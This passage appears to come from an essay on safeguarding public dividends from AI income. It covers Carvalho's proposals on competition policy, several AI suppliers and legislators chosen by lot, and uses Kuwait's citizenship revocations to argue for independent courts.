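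Carvalho focuses on limiting the power of anyone who could stop the payments. He wants competition authorities to consider how much of the whole economy a person or company controls, as well as their share of a single market. If several independent companies supplied AI, no single one could cut off a country or group it disliked. He also proposes choosing some legislators at random from the population, as ancient Athens did for many offices, because the AI industry would find it harder to select and finance them. These legislators would know less about government than professional politicians, and they could protect a dividend only while the army and police obeyed the legislature.

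Each of these payments also depends on who counts as a member of the public. Kuwait revoked people's citizenship without first abolishing the benefits that came with it. A constitutional guarantee that every citizen receives a share of AI income would not have helped those people unless they could challenge the revocation in an independent court.
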